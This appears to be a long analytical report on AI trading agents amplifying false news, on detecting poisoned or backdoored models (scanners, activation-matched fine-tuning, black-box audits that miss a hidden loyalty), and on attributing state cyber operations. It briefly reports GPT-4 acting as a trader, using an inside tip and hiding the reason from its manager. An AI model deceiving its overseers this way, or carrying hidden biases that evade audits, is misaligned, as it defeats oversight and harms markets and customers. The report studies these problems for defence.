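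Wang and Saxena also tested the models with the false AP report from 2013. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the report named Barack Obama, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It apparently recognized the old hoax but was no better at judging a new one. DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases. Luna almost always held its shares, and its answers stated that the report needed confirmation, much like the software that kept some firms out of the 2013 crash.

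In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Luna was less careful with this release, and all three models sold every time they read it.

Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one stock, with a true value of $100 a share, to see how these decisions would affect its price. Up to 800 agents held 300 shares each. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, choosing each option as often as the researchers had measured for the real models. Other simulated traders bought when the price fell below $100 and sold when it rose above. The researchers ran each version 50 times and counted any fall of at least 5% as a crash.

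Without AI agents, the false headline lowered the price by only 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash in 2% of runs, and with 200 agents, in 92%. With 400 agents, it caused a crash in every run, whichever model the agents used, and the price fell by almost 10% on average. The agents' 120,000 shares were worth about $12 million. In a separate test, a simulated seller sold the same number of shares over ten minutes, and the price fell by only 2.6%. The agents did more damage because they all sold within about four minutes, faster than other traders could buy.

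AI agents could also make a crash worse without any false news. Wang and Saxena simulated a fall of 9.2%, similar to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share indexes dropped more than 5% and recovered within minutes. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the fall grew to 17.3%, because DeepSeek often sold when the price was already falling. Luna traded only on headlines, so it made no difference to this crash.

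### The pause that never started

American exchanges pause trading in a share if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. For large companies in the simulation, this range was 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. Trading did not pause in any of the 300 runs in which 200 or 400 agents reacted to the false headline. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell with the price, and the permitted range moved down with it. A faster crash would have been more likely to trigger the pause.

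Wang and Saxena then tested three other safeguards. The first automatically froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The second limited how many shares an agent could hold and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. Neither waited for the AI model to make a decision. The third let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the average largest falls were as follows:

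| Safeguards | After the false headline | In the 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt with position and loss limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The halt and the limits together prevented every crash that the agents would have caused and stopped them from worsening the 2010-sized crash. Requiring a second source worked even better against the false headline, but it didn't help when agents were reacting to prices. It also works only if the second source is independent, because the agents will treat a false report as confirmed if another outlet copies it.

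The effect of a limit depends heavily on its design. A common alternative is a stop-loss order, which sells a holding automatically once it has lost a certain amount. When Wang and Saxena replaced the trading stop with a 3% stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each wave of automatic sales pushed the price low enough to trigger the next.

The automatic halt also interrupts trading when there is no shock, on average 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times an hour with 400 Gemini agents. A less sensitive halt would interrupt them less often but allow slightly larger falls.

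### How far to trust the simulations

Wang and Saxena simulated a market about as active as trading in a little-known company's shares. In a market ten times as active, it took about 3,000 agents to cause a crash in nearly every run. That is still a small number, but they would all have to own the same share, read the same headline and sell everything.

The agents were also unrealistically alike. In the main experiment they all held the same number of shares and made decisions at the same intervals. When the researchers varied the interval between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs and 600 agents in 97%. Large investors usually divide a sale into smaller orders to avoid moving the price against themselves. When each simulated agent divided its sale into four, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 always did.

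Mixing the three models hardly helped. A mixed group of 200 agents caused a crash in 92% of runs, about as often as 200 DeepSeek agents did. Using several vendors gives little protection against false news if their models all respond to it the same way.

Most of the simulated trading relied on a table of earlier answers, with only nine from each model for each situation. To check the table, Wang and Saxena had Luna make every decision live in the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the table. This supports using the table, but the models still could not search for more information before trading, as a real agent might.

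Other tests suggest that false news may change fewer trades when agents are more elaborate. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading, describes an experiment in which 69% of the fake news items reached an agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade. If fewer trades change, a crash would probably require more agents. *The Black Tuesday Attack* (Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues, 2025) argues that someone could cause a crash by tricking forecasting models into predicting one, but nobody has tried this in a real market.

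### Experiments in which AI agents followed the crowd less

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a laboratory experiment with AI models in place of human traders and found that AI agents may be less prone to herding than people. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see earlier traders' decisions. Human traders sometimes ignored their hint and copied the others, while the AI agents relied more on their private information. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice might therefore lead to fewer price bubbles. The agents would still follow the crowd when the researchers told them to maximise profit and copying was the rational choice.

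These results seem to contradict the simulations because the experiments measured different things. In the Federal Reserve's experiment, herding meant disregarding one's own information to copy others. The agents that read the false headline in Wang and Saxena's market sold together because they had read the same thing and interpreted it the same way, without copying each other.

An agent that relies on its own information helps stabilise the market if other agents have different information. It gives no protection when the agents all have the same false report, and it may do harm, because it will keep selling while better-informed traders are buying. A state that wanted to move a market with false news would therefore care more about how many AI agents use the same sources than about whether they copy each other.

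Some agents in the simulations also copied each other indirectly, through the price. DeepSeek agents sold because other agents' sales had lowered the price. Luna agents did not do this by default, but when Wang and Saxena told some of them to trade like investors who follow price trends, they too began to make crashes worse. How much falling prices lead to more selling therefore depends on the model and the instructions it receives.

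### How many AI agents trade

Ordinary investors can already let AI agents trade for them. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, had more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026. They calculate that about 1% of these accounts, or 1,500 agents, would be enough to crash a market five times as active as their basic simulated one. But Robinhood's customers own many different shares and may use different models, and their agents may need permission before selling everything.

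Published designs for trading agents contain few safeguards. Wang and Saxena examined 15 and found that none described a way to stop trading without waiting for the AI model, and none both tracked where its news came from and checked it against another source. Code was public for seven, and none of those seven enforced a loss limit outside the model. Most of the designs are research prototypes that don't place real orders, and a broker may add its own limits, but developers do copy them. The most popular has more than 100,000 "stars", or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

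Banks and funds manage much larger sums and rarely disclose how much freedom they give AI models. When a bank's analysts read a model's summary of the news, the model's mistakes can mislead them, but they still have time to question a strange headline. The simulations provide little evidence about this more common arrangement.

### What regulators are worried about

In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's major economies, named correlated trading as one of the main risks of AI, alongside dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks and poor models or data. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. Regulators therefore have a plausible concern but little data on how many firms rely on the same model.

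The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models or data might take similar positions and then all sell in a crisis. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank said publicly in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about AI agents at brokers, including whether they might make correlated trades.

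Regulation lags behind these concerns. American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on financial models in April 2026, but Ren and colleagues note that the new version calls generative and agentic AI novel and rapidly evolving and leaves both outside its scope. European regulators have so far held trading firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others. This gives firms good reason to test a vendor's model, but no firm can see how many of its competitors would sell at the same moment.

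These warnings are mainly about accidents and ordinary similarity between models. The problems they describe can occur without anyone tampering with a model, and the warnings are not evidence that a state has done so.

### A false report and an altered model

Ross and colleagues' analysis also helps to explain why false information and a tampered model are different threats. They divide an agent's trading error into a part shared with agents that use the same model family, a part shared with every agent in the same circumstances, and a part unique to that agent. Mixing models from several families reduces the first part but not the second.

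A false news report affects every agent that reads it, even those running on unaltered models. An altered model affects only the agents that use it, but it can do so even when all their information is true. If a tenth of the trading in a market relies on an altered model, and the change makes those agents buy 1% more of a share, total buying of that share rises by about 0.1%. Using models from several vendors therefore limits the damage from tampering with one of them, although it did little against the false headline in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

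A false report is also much easier to correct than an altered model. AP knew within minutes that it had not written the post, and everyone could see which statement was false. An altered model might make thousands of slightly skewed decisions without producing a statement that anyone could retract. It could also keep influencing trades until its vendor replaced it, whereas the 2013 hoax moved prices for only a few minutes.

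The closest real example of faulty software moving share prices is an accident at Knight Capital, then one of the largest trading firms on the New York Stock Exchange. In August 2012 the firm installed new software that conflicted with some of its old code. According to the CFTC, the software bought and sold far more than Knight intended, disrupted the share prices of almost 150 companies and cost the firm $440 million. People reportedly took about 40 minutes to intervene. Nobody had fed the software false news, only Knight was running it, and the losses gave the firm an urgent reason to find the fault.

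Anyone who altered a shared model to influence a market would presumably try to avoid such obvious losses. The automatic halt in Wang and Saxena's simulation stops trading after a sharp fall, so it could interrupt a sell-off if an altered model suddenly advised all its users to sell. It would not stop a model that made users slightly more willing to buy one country's bonds every day for a year. Checking the news against a second source wouldn't help either, because the news could be accurate.

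## Finding an altered model or a coordinated effect

A slow bias in a shared model can continue until somebody finds it. Evidence of tampering might turn up in the vendor's training data, the model's files, the model's behaviour or internal workings, or its users' trades and purchases. Few people could search all four, and probably only a regulator could collect trades from many firms.

### Training data

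A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from, who has changed it and which models the vendor trained on it. It can't show whether the data is poisoned, but once someone has found a bad example, the vendor can use the record to trace everything else from the same supplier or the same employee's account, and every model trained on any of this data.

However, vendors write these records themselves, and even honest ones can get details wrong. Ren and colleagues cite a test of models from 2026 whose knowledge ended three to six months earlier than their vendors had stated.

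Screening means checking the training examples themselves. In an experiment for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated 100 random conversations from each of several partly poisoned training sets on a scale of 1 to 5, with 5 the most worrying.

| Share of the training set poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
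| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The number of false alarms stayed at two, but there were fewer poisoned conversations to find, so the share of correct alarms fell from 71% to 33%. The paper still describes this result as useful, because one correct alarm is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a small dataset, but two false alarms in about 90 harmless conversations is a rate of about 2%. At that rate, a million harmless documents would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

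The poisoned conversations were also fairly conspicuous because they encouraged extreme and harmful actions, whereas a paragraph that praises one aircraft manufacturer over another would not raise suspicion. Attackers may be able to write poisoned data that screening misses, so screening is not enough by itself.

### Model files

A checksum is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one of a model's parameters changes the checksum, so a company can check its copy by comparing the copy's checksum with the one the vendor published. A digital signature lets the company confirm that the file came from the vendor. These checks reveal a model that somebody swapped or altered after the vendor signed it, but not one that somebody poisoned earlier. SolarWinds, for example, signed software that already contained the intruders' code.

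A model's files can also contain ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code, which can run as soon as somebody loads the model, from hidden behaviour in the trained parameters. Malware scanners look for malicious code and are little help with the parameters, which are only numbers.

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that a very small edit to a model's parameters could give an agent a backdoor. The company has not seen attackers use the technique. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft advises comparing every copy of a model with the original it was supposedly built from, before using it and after each update. The comparison can reveal this kind of edit because it makes large changes to a few parameters, while ordinary further training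 changes them broadly. The advice also applies to models that a company trains itself, because an intruder could reach them through an employee's account or a storage system.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that AI agents can spot such edits. But they make many more mistakes when they have no original model to compare against. *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, reports that detection methods built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of altered test models without using an original, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%.

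Comparing a model with the original reveals only changes made after the original. If the vendor introduced a bias before releasing the first version, a customer has no version without the bias to compare it with. A customer of a hosted model has no file to compare and can check whether the model has changed only by asking it questions.

### Questioning a model from outside

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* also tested whether auditors could find a hidden loyalty from a model's answers alone. The researchers trained Qwen models of three sizes to favour one politician under narrow conditions. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met those conditions. The auditors tried five questioning techniques and an automated tool that held longer conversations with the models.

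None of these methods found the loyalty unless the auditors knew which politician the models favoured, even if they knew the conditions that set it off. When the auditors knew the politician but not the conditions, the five techniques revealed the loyalty in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the technique and the model. The researchers made only 30 attempts for each combination, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

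Even auditors who knew both the politician and the conditions could be misled. In the automated conversations, the smallest altered model showed the loyalty 40% of the time, but the unaltered version gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time. Auditors therefore need comparisons, such as results for other politicians. When the researchers applied the five techniques to the medium-sized model with the right politician's name, they found apparent loyalty in 18% of attempts, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians.

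An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular beneficiary could test every plausible one in every plausible situation. The paper describes such an exhaustive search as too expensive. Testing 1,000 companies in 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take two million conversations. A large vendor could perhaps afford that, but if 1% of the 100,000 combinations gave a false alarm, it would have about 1,000 to investigate. The real beneficiary might also not be among the companies tested.

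A constant bias is easier to test for. A vendor or a large customer could give the model the same set of purchasing decisions after every update and compare the answers, though detecting a small shift would still require thousands of them.

### Looking inside the model

Testers who have a model's files can examine how it works internally. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing their triggers. Poisoned models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and the scanner relies on this.

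The scanner first makes the model produce 510 passages without giving it a question, and looks for fragments that recur. It then adds each fragment to ordinary prompts. If a fragment is a trigger, the model tends to process it separately from the rest of the prompt, write more predictably and depart from its usual answer. The scanner ranks the fragments by these signs and checks whether any of the top ten greatly changes what the model does.

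The researchers tested the scanner on 47 altered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed sentence, and the scanner caught 36, or 88%. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

The 47 models had only two different backdoors between them, which limits how far these results generalize. The scanner's last step also needs a measure of what counts as a suspicious change. The tests used the similarity of the answers for the first backdoor and a code analysis tool for the second. Detecting a hidden preference among suppliers would require another measure. The 13 clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, all 13 would pass about 5% of the time.

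Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several and says it doesn't work on models that outsiders can reach only through a vendor's service. Scanners also seem to do worse when someone other than their developers tests them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that two earlier scanners caught fewer altered models than the original papers had claimed. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) later looked for memorised examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak signs of them.

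One method requires the suspect model's files and another model that the tester trusts. The tester trains the trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns how the suspect normally works, but it doesn't learn hidden behaviour that those prompts never trigger. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for those where their internal activity differs most.

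Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. In every one, prompts containing the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above average, while the threshold for the most unusual 5% of ordinary prompts was 1.6.

A tester wouldn't know the real trigger, so the scores for related prompts matter more than the score for the trigger itself. One model had a backdoor that responded to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and expressions of obsession with fictional series in general scored 2.7, which would have given a tester who knew nothing about the backdoor two good clues.

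The method gives a person a ranked list of prompt groups to investigate. It would produce a list even for a clean model, because about 26 of the 518 groups the researchers used will always be in the most unusual 5%. The signal was much weaker for censorship in two Chinese models. Haselhorst and colleagues say that the method can't show whether anyone installed a behaviour on purpose, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method looks for behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions, so it isn't meant to detect a constant bias.

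A vendor can also monitor a model's internal activity while people use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple monitors detected that a model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is guesswork. The monitors worked without information about the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a method that almost perfectly separated prompts with a trigger from those without one in two small models, but the researchers already knew the triggers. A hidden commercial preference might be much harder to detect, because recommending a supplier is normal behaviour for a model.

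### Why most alarms would be false

If altered models are rare, even a good test will raise mostly false alarms. Let *p* be the proportion of models that somebody has altered, *s* the proportion of altered models that the test flags, and *f* the proportion of unaltered models that it flags by mistake. Then:

**Proportion of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)**

Suppose somebody has altered one model in 10,000, and a test catches 90% of altered models but wrongly flags 1% of unaltered ones. A collection of a million models would include 100 altered ones, and the test would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 unaltered models, or 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, about 0.9%, would be real.

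A second test can improve this greatly if it is independent, meaning that an error in one test doesn't make an error in the other more likely. The table assumes that each further test has the same error rates as the first and that testers apply it only to models that have failed every earlier test.

| Tests | Altered models flagged | Unaltered models flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
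| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two, independent | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three, independent | 73 | 1 | 99% |
| Two, with the second repeating half of the first's false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

The cost is that more altered models escape. One test misses 10 of the 100, two miss 19 and three miss 27.

The last row shows how much the result depends on the methods making independent mistakes. Microsoft's scanner and activation-matched fine-tuning use different kinds of evidence, so they should share fewer mistakes than two versions of the same scanner would. But neither paper measures how often both methods would flag the same clean model.

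Some reported error rates are worse than those in the example. At the rates Zeng and colleagues give for their tests without an original model, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

Nobody knows how many models have been altered, so one in 10,000 is only an assumption. If testers have a good reason to suspect a model, an alarm from the same test is much more likely to be real. Among models with a one in ten chance of having been altered, 91% of the alarms from the 90% test would be real.

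False alarms are mainly a problem for public collections with huge numbers of models. Far fewer models are widely shared. If ten vendors each released 20 updates a year, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about two false alarms a year, few enough for investigators to look into each one thoroughly.

### Trades that are too similar

Even if nobody can examine a model, its effects might be visible in what its users buy. The economists Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny developed an established measure of herding for investment funds, which compares the share of traders buying one stock with the share buying across all stocks. If half of all traders are usually buyers, but 70 of the 100 who trade a particular stock buy it, the gap is 20 percentage points. The measure subtracts the average gap that chance alone would produce, about 4 points for 100 traders, which leaves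 16.

In their survey, Ren and colleagues found no study that applied this measure to live trading by AI agents, and none that recorded coordination between agents across firms in a live market. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations or from agents within a single firm. Some of the data for such studies already exists, because AI agents trade real money in public contests and anyone can verify many of the trades on a blockchain.

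A high score would show that the agents had acted alike, but not why. The company whose stock they bought might have published excellent results. The agents might all have read the same false report, or they might use similar models that nobody has altered. Any of these could produce the same orders as tampering.

Each firm's own checks may not help either. Ren and colleagues describe a lending simulation in which every agent passed its own fairness test, but the agents as a group disadvantaged some borrowers. A slight lean towards one country's bonds might likewise look unremarkable at every firm that has it.

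### The records regulators would need

Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that would help someone reconstruct an agent's decision. The following would be especially useful for telling one explanation from another:

| Record | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Each input, with its source and time | Whether the agents relied on the same false report |
| Model version and settings | Whether only users of one version changed their behaviour |
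| Messages between agents | Whether the agents coordinated directly |
| Human approvals and overrides | Whether people made the decision |
| Orders and holdings confirmed by a broker or exchange | Whether the agents' own accounts are accurate |
| Repeated runs on the same inputs | Whether a decision was just random variation |

Suppose a vendor updates its model, and purchases then rise from 50% to 56% of the trades that its users' agents make in one government's bonds. Among agents that use other models, the figure rises from 50% to 54%. News that reached everyone could explain 4 points of the rise, but the other 2 appear only among users of the updated model, so regulators would have a reason to examine that model. The update could still have changed the agents' choices by accident, as apparently happened when Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash.

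To make this comparison, regulators have to know which version each agent was using. The firms may not know themselves, because vendors can update hosted models without telling them. Regulators would also need access to the old version to run both on the same inputs. They would have to run each more than once, because in one experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, leading models repeated their decision on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time.

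Asking the agents why they traded would be easier but much less reliable. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 acted as a trader under pressure and received an inside tip. It usually traded on the tip and then usually hid the real reason from its manager. An agent built on an altered model might not reveal the alteration in its explanation either.

Reconstructing a single decision requires a record of the inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model version and any human involvement. No study in the survey records all five, and the most complete ones record three.

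Existing rules don't fill the gap. American brokers have to keep electronic records so that any alteration leaves a trace, but the rules don't settle whether an agent's instructions, retrieved documents and memory count as records. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include algorithmic trading. Six months of logs might also be too few to reveal a small bias that built up over several years. The Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI agents herding under stress. None of the official texts in the survey specifies a format for an agent's records.

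Purchases would be harder to monitor than trades, because regulators don't generally collect orders from shops as they do from stock exchanges. A large marketplace could compare what different companies' agents buy on its site, but it might not see which model each agent used, and it would have commercial reasons to favour some sellers.

An unexplained pattern in the market could make tests of the model far more useful. If a supplier's sales rise mainly among users of one model, auditors can investigate a specific beneficiary, product and version instead of searching through thousands of possibilities. If the vendor has kept the previous version, auditors can give both versions the same purchasing decision several thousand times and see whether the new one chooses that supplier more often. This could confirm that the model's preference had changed, but it would not show who was responsible.

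## Proving that a state did it

An audit might show that a new version of a model favours one country's suppliers. To blame another state for this, a government also has to show that somebody made the change deliberately, who that was, and why the state is responsible for what they did. To blame the state for economic harm as well, it has to show that the change caused the harm.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
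|---|---|
| Was the change deliberate? | Training data, earlier versions, instructions to staff, signs of concealment |
| Who made it? | Access logs, reused tools or servers, payments, witnesses |
| Is a state responsible? | Orders, employment records, intercepted messages, government files |
| Did it cause the economic effect? | Purchases or prices with and without the altered model |

Concealment is some of the best evidence of intent. The intruders at Juniper swapped a constant and altered the self-test that would have caught the swap. A careless programmer might do one of these by accident, but is unlikely to do both. Similarly, an employee at an AI vendor might add biased training examples and delete the test that would have caught them.

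Skilled intruders leave false clues, which makes the culprit harder to identify. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made parts of their malware resemble the work of a North Korean group. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. At a vendor, a log may show which employee's account made a change, but not who was using the account.

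Investigators may identify the hackers, or suspect the right government, and still be unable to prove that a state was responsible. Prosecutors named two members of the Syrian Electronic Army, but alleged only that they had hacked "in support of" the Syrian government. In the Crypto AG case, people suspected the right governments for decades and Swiss police investigated twice, but the conclusive evidence came from the intelligence services' own files.

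An accusation can also be probably wrong even when each part of it is more likely than not. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that a change was deliberate. If it was, they are 80% sure who made it. If they are right about that too, they are 70% sure that a state is responsible, and if so, 60% sure that the change caused the economic effect. Each figure assumes that the earlier answers are right, so the chance that the whole accusation is true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30%.

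### How sure an institution has to be

American intelligence agencies have a common scale for likelihood. "Likely" means a 55–80% chance, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. They rate their confidence separately, as low, moderate or high, according to the quality of their sources and reasoning. An agency could therefore judge with low confidence that something is very likely, if its only evidence is one plausible informant. High-confidence judgments can still be wrong, as in 2002, when the agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes.

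A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the probable cause needed for an indictment. Probable cause means reasonable grounds to believe that the accused committed the crime. Foreign intelligence officers rarely stand trial in the country that charges them, so prosecutors may never have to prove the charges beyond reasonable doubt.

Governments can impose sanctions with less evidence than a conviction requires. The US Treasury needs "reason to believe" that a person meets the criteria. It can rely on classified material, and American judges give it considerable deference. The EU's courts are somewhat stricter and require a "sufficiently solid factual basis" for a listing. A sanctions listing therefore doesn't show that the government's evidence would convince a jury.

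### When a state answers for what others do

International law has its own rules for deciding whose conduct counts as a state's. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted the most widely used version in August 2001. The Centre for International Law reproduces it in *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for its own organs, such as its ministries, army and intelligence services. If an intelligence officer alters a model as part of the job, nobody has to prove that a minister ordered it. Article 7 makes the state responsible even if the officer exceeded their authority or disobeyed instructions.

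Under Article 8, the conduct of private people and companies counts as a state's only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test of control in 1986, when it decided Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed and equipped. The court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras but not for their abuses, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

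In 1999 an international criminal tribunal preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups. The International Court of Justice returned to effective control in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but it did not attribute their acts to Serbia, despite extensive Serbian support. It also held that exceptionally grave charges against a state must be proved by "fully conclusive" evidence, and that the same standard applies to attribution. Biasing a purchasing assistant is far less grave than genocide, so a court might accept weaker evidence, but no international court has ruled on a comparable case.

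Under these rules, state responsibility depends on the vendor's relationship with its government. If an intelligence service tells a private vendor to bias its model, the vendor is acting on instructions, and the state is responsible. If the vendor biases the model because its managers hope to please the government, the state probably isn't responsible, even if customers suffer the same harm. Subsidies or a large government shareholding would not be enough alone. The accuser would have to show that the state used its influence to obtain this particular change. Under China's National Intelligence Law, the authorities could make such a request, but the law is not evidence that they did.

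Proving that a state manipulated a model also doesn't settle whether the manipulation was illegal. There is no treaty on biased AI models, and lawyers disagree about when a foreign cyber operation that causes only economic harm breaks international law.

A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that accusations of wrongful cyber operations against states "should be substantiated". The experts added that tracing an attack to a country's territory or equipment may not be enough to blame its government. They did not say how much evidence a government needs or whether it must publish any, and their recommendation isn't legally binding. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that governments have no legal duty to disclose the evidence behind an attribution.

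### Publishing evidence and protecting sources

Outsiders have good reasons to want the evidence, because the accuser is often a rival of the accused and its allies may repeat the accusation without having evidence of their own. Published details also let other organisations check whether they are victims and let researchers find mistakes.

However, an accuser that discloses its evidence can lose the source. In 1986 President Reagan publicly used decoded messages to blame Libya for the bombing of a West Berlin discotheque, which made Iran suspicious of its Crypto machines. A state that learns which server or employee exposed it will probably stop using them.

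If investigators publish a backdoor's trigger words as evidence, anyone can use them on copies of the tampered model that are still running. A vendor could replace a hosted model before publication, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Investigators could delay releasing the trigger until users have had time to switch models, or let an independent laboratory examine the evidence privately.

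Some evidence reveals less about its source. After the Bybit theft, the FBI published cryptocurrency addresses where the hackers had put the stolen money. Anyone could trace the money on public ledgers, but the addresses alone don't show how the FBI linked them to North Korea.

### How governments attributed the four incidents

| Incident | Formal American accusation | Delay | Evidence available at the time |
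|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Russia's military, February 2018 | Nearly eight months | Private researchers' analysis of the code, and brief government statements |
| SolarWinds | Russia's foreign intelligence service, April 2021 | Four months after discovery | Technical advice on the service's methods, little on how agencies knew |
| XZ Utils | None | – | The code, the project's messages and its history |
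| Binance | North Korea, October 2026 | Two days | Cryptocurrency addresses |

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya four days after the attack. ESET, the Slovak company that found the hidden code in M.E.Doc, had already linked NotPetya to a group behind earlier attacks on Ukraine. Britain and the United States did not blame Russia until 15 February 2018. Britain said that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, while the White House statement was a few sentences long and included no technical evidence. American prosecutors made the most detailed case in October 2020, when they charged six Russian military intelligence officers and alleged that four of them had written parts of NotPetya. If that is true, Russia is responsible under Article 4, and there is no need to show effective control. Russia denies involvement, and no trial has tested the charges.

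The United States became more specific and more confident in blaming Russia for the SolarWinds hack. In January 2021 American agencies wrote that the intruders were "likely Russian in origin", which left open whether they worked for the state. In April the White House named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and said that the intelligence agencies had high confidence in this. Outsiders would have struggled to reach the same conclusion from the code. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had found similarities between the code and a program that researchers associate with the FSB, a different Russian agency. It warned that the intruders might have planted the similarities or just borrowed ideas.

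XZ Utils shows that openness isn't enough to prove who was responsible. No government has publicly accused anyone, although researchers could read Jia Tan's code and messages and see the time of each contribution. Most timestamps had a time zone that matches China's, but a few had one used in eastern Europe, and Jia Tan worked on Chinese holidays and took Christmas off. Anyone can set a computer to the wrong time zone, so the clues might show where Jia Tan lived, or Jia Tan might have planted them to mislead investigators.

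The accusation over the Binance theft came much faster than the others. The theft took place on Thursday 29 October, and by Saturday the FBI had stated, without qualification, that North Korea "was responsible". It attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a group it had already blamed for stealing about $1.5 billion from the Bybit exchange in 2025. That history makes the speed less surprising, because investigators could compare the methods and the movement of money with earlier cases. But it also means that the attribution depends partly on earlier attributions being right.

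Tracing stolen money may also fail to show who stole it. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, as saying that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers. People who think they are watching North Korea move the money may therefore be watching somebody else. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said that the hackers had destroyed tools and traces as they went. Binance also blamed North Korea, and said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts against it in 2026. Binance had good reason to know who was targeting it, but it also had an incentive to blame a state, because losing $6.3 billion to a state's best hackers is less embarrassing than losing it to ordinary criminals.

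ABC News' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack, criticizes FBI probe* (2026) reports that Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, called the accusation "a trite provocation". A state can easily deny involvement whether or not it is guilty, so the denial is weak evidence either way. President Trump undercut the FBI when he told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea." He did something similar after SolarWinds, suggesting that China might be responsible a day after his secretary of state had blamed Russia. If the accusing country's president sounds unsure, other governments can more easily justify staying out of the dispute.

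On 23 November, the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a legal action to take permanent control of $1.1 billion of the stolen money. Such cases are usually civil, so prosecutors need only show that the money probably came from a crime. They could win without proving that North Korea's government was behind the theft.

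### What attribution decided for Merck

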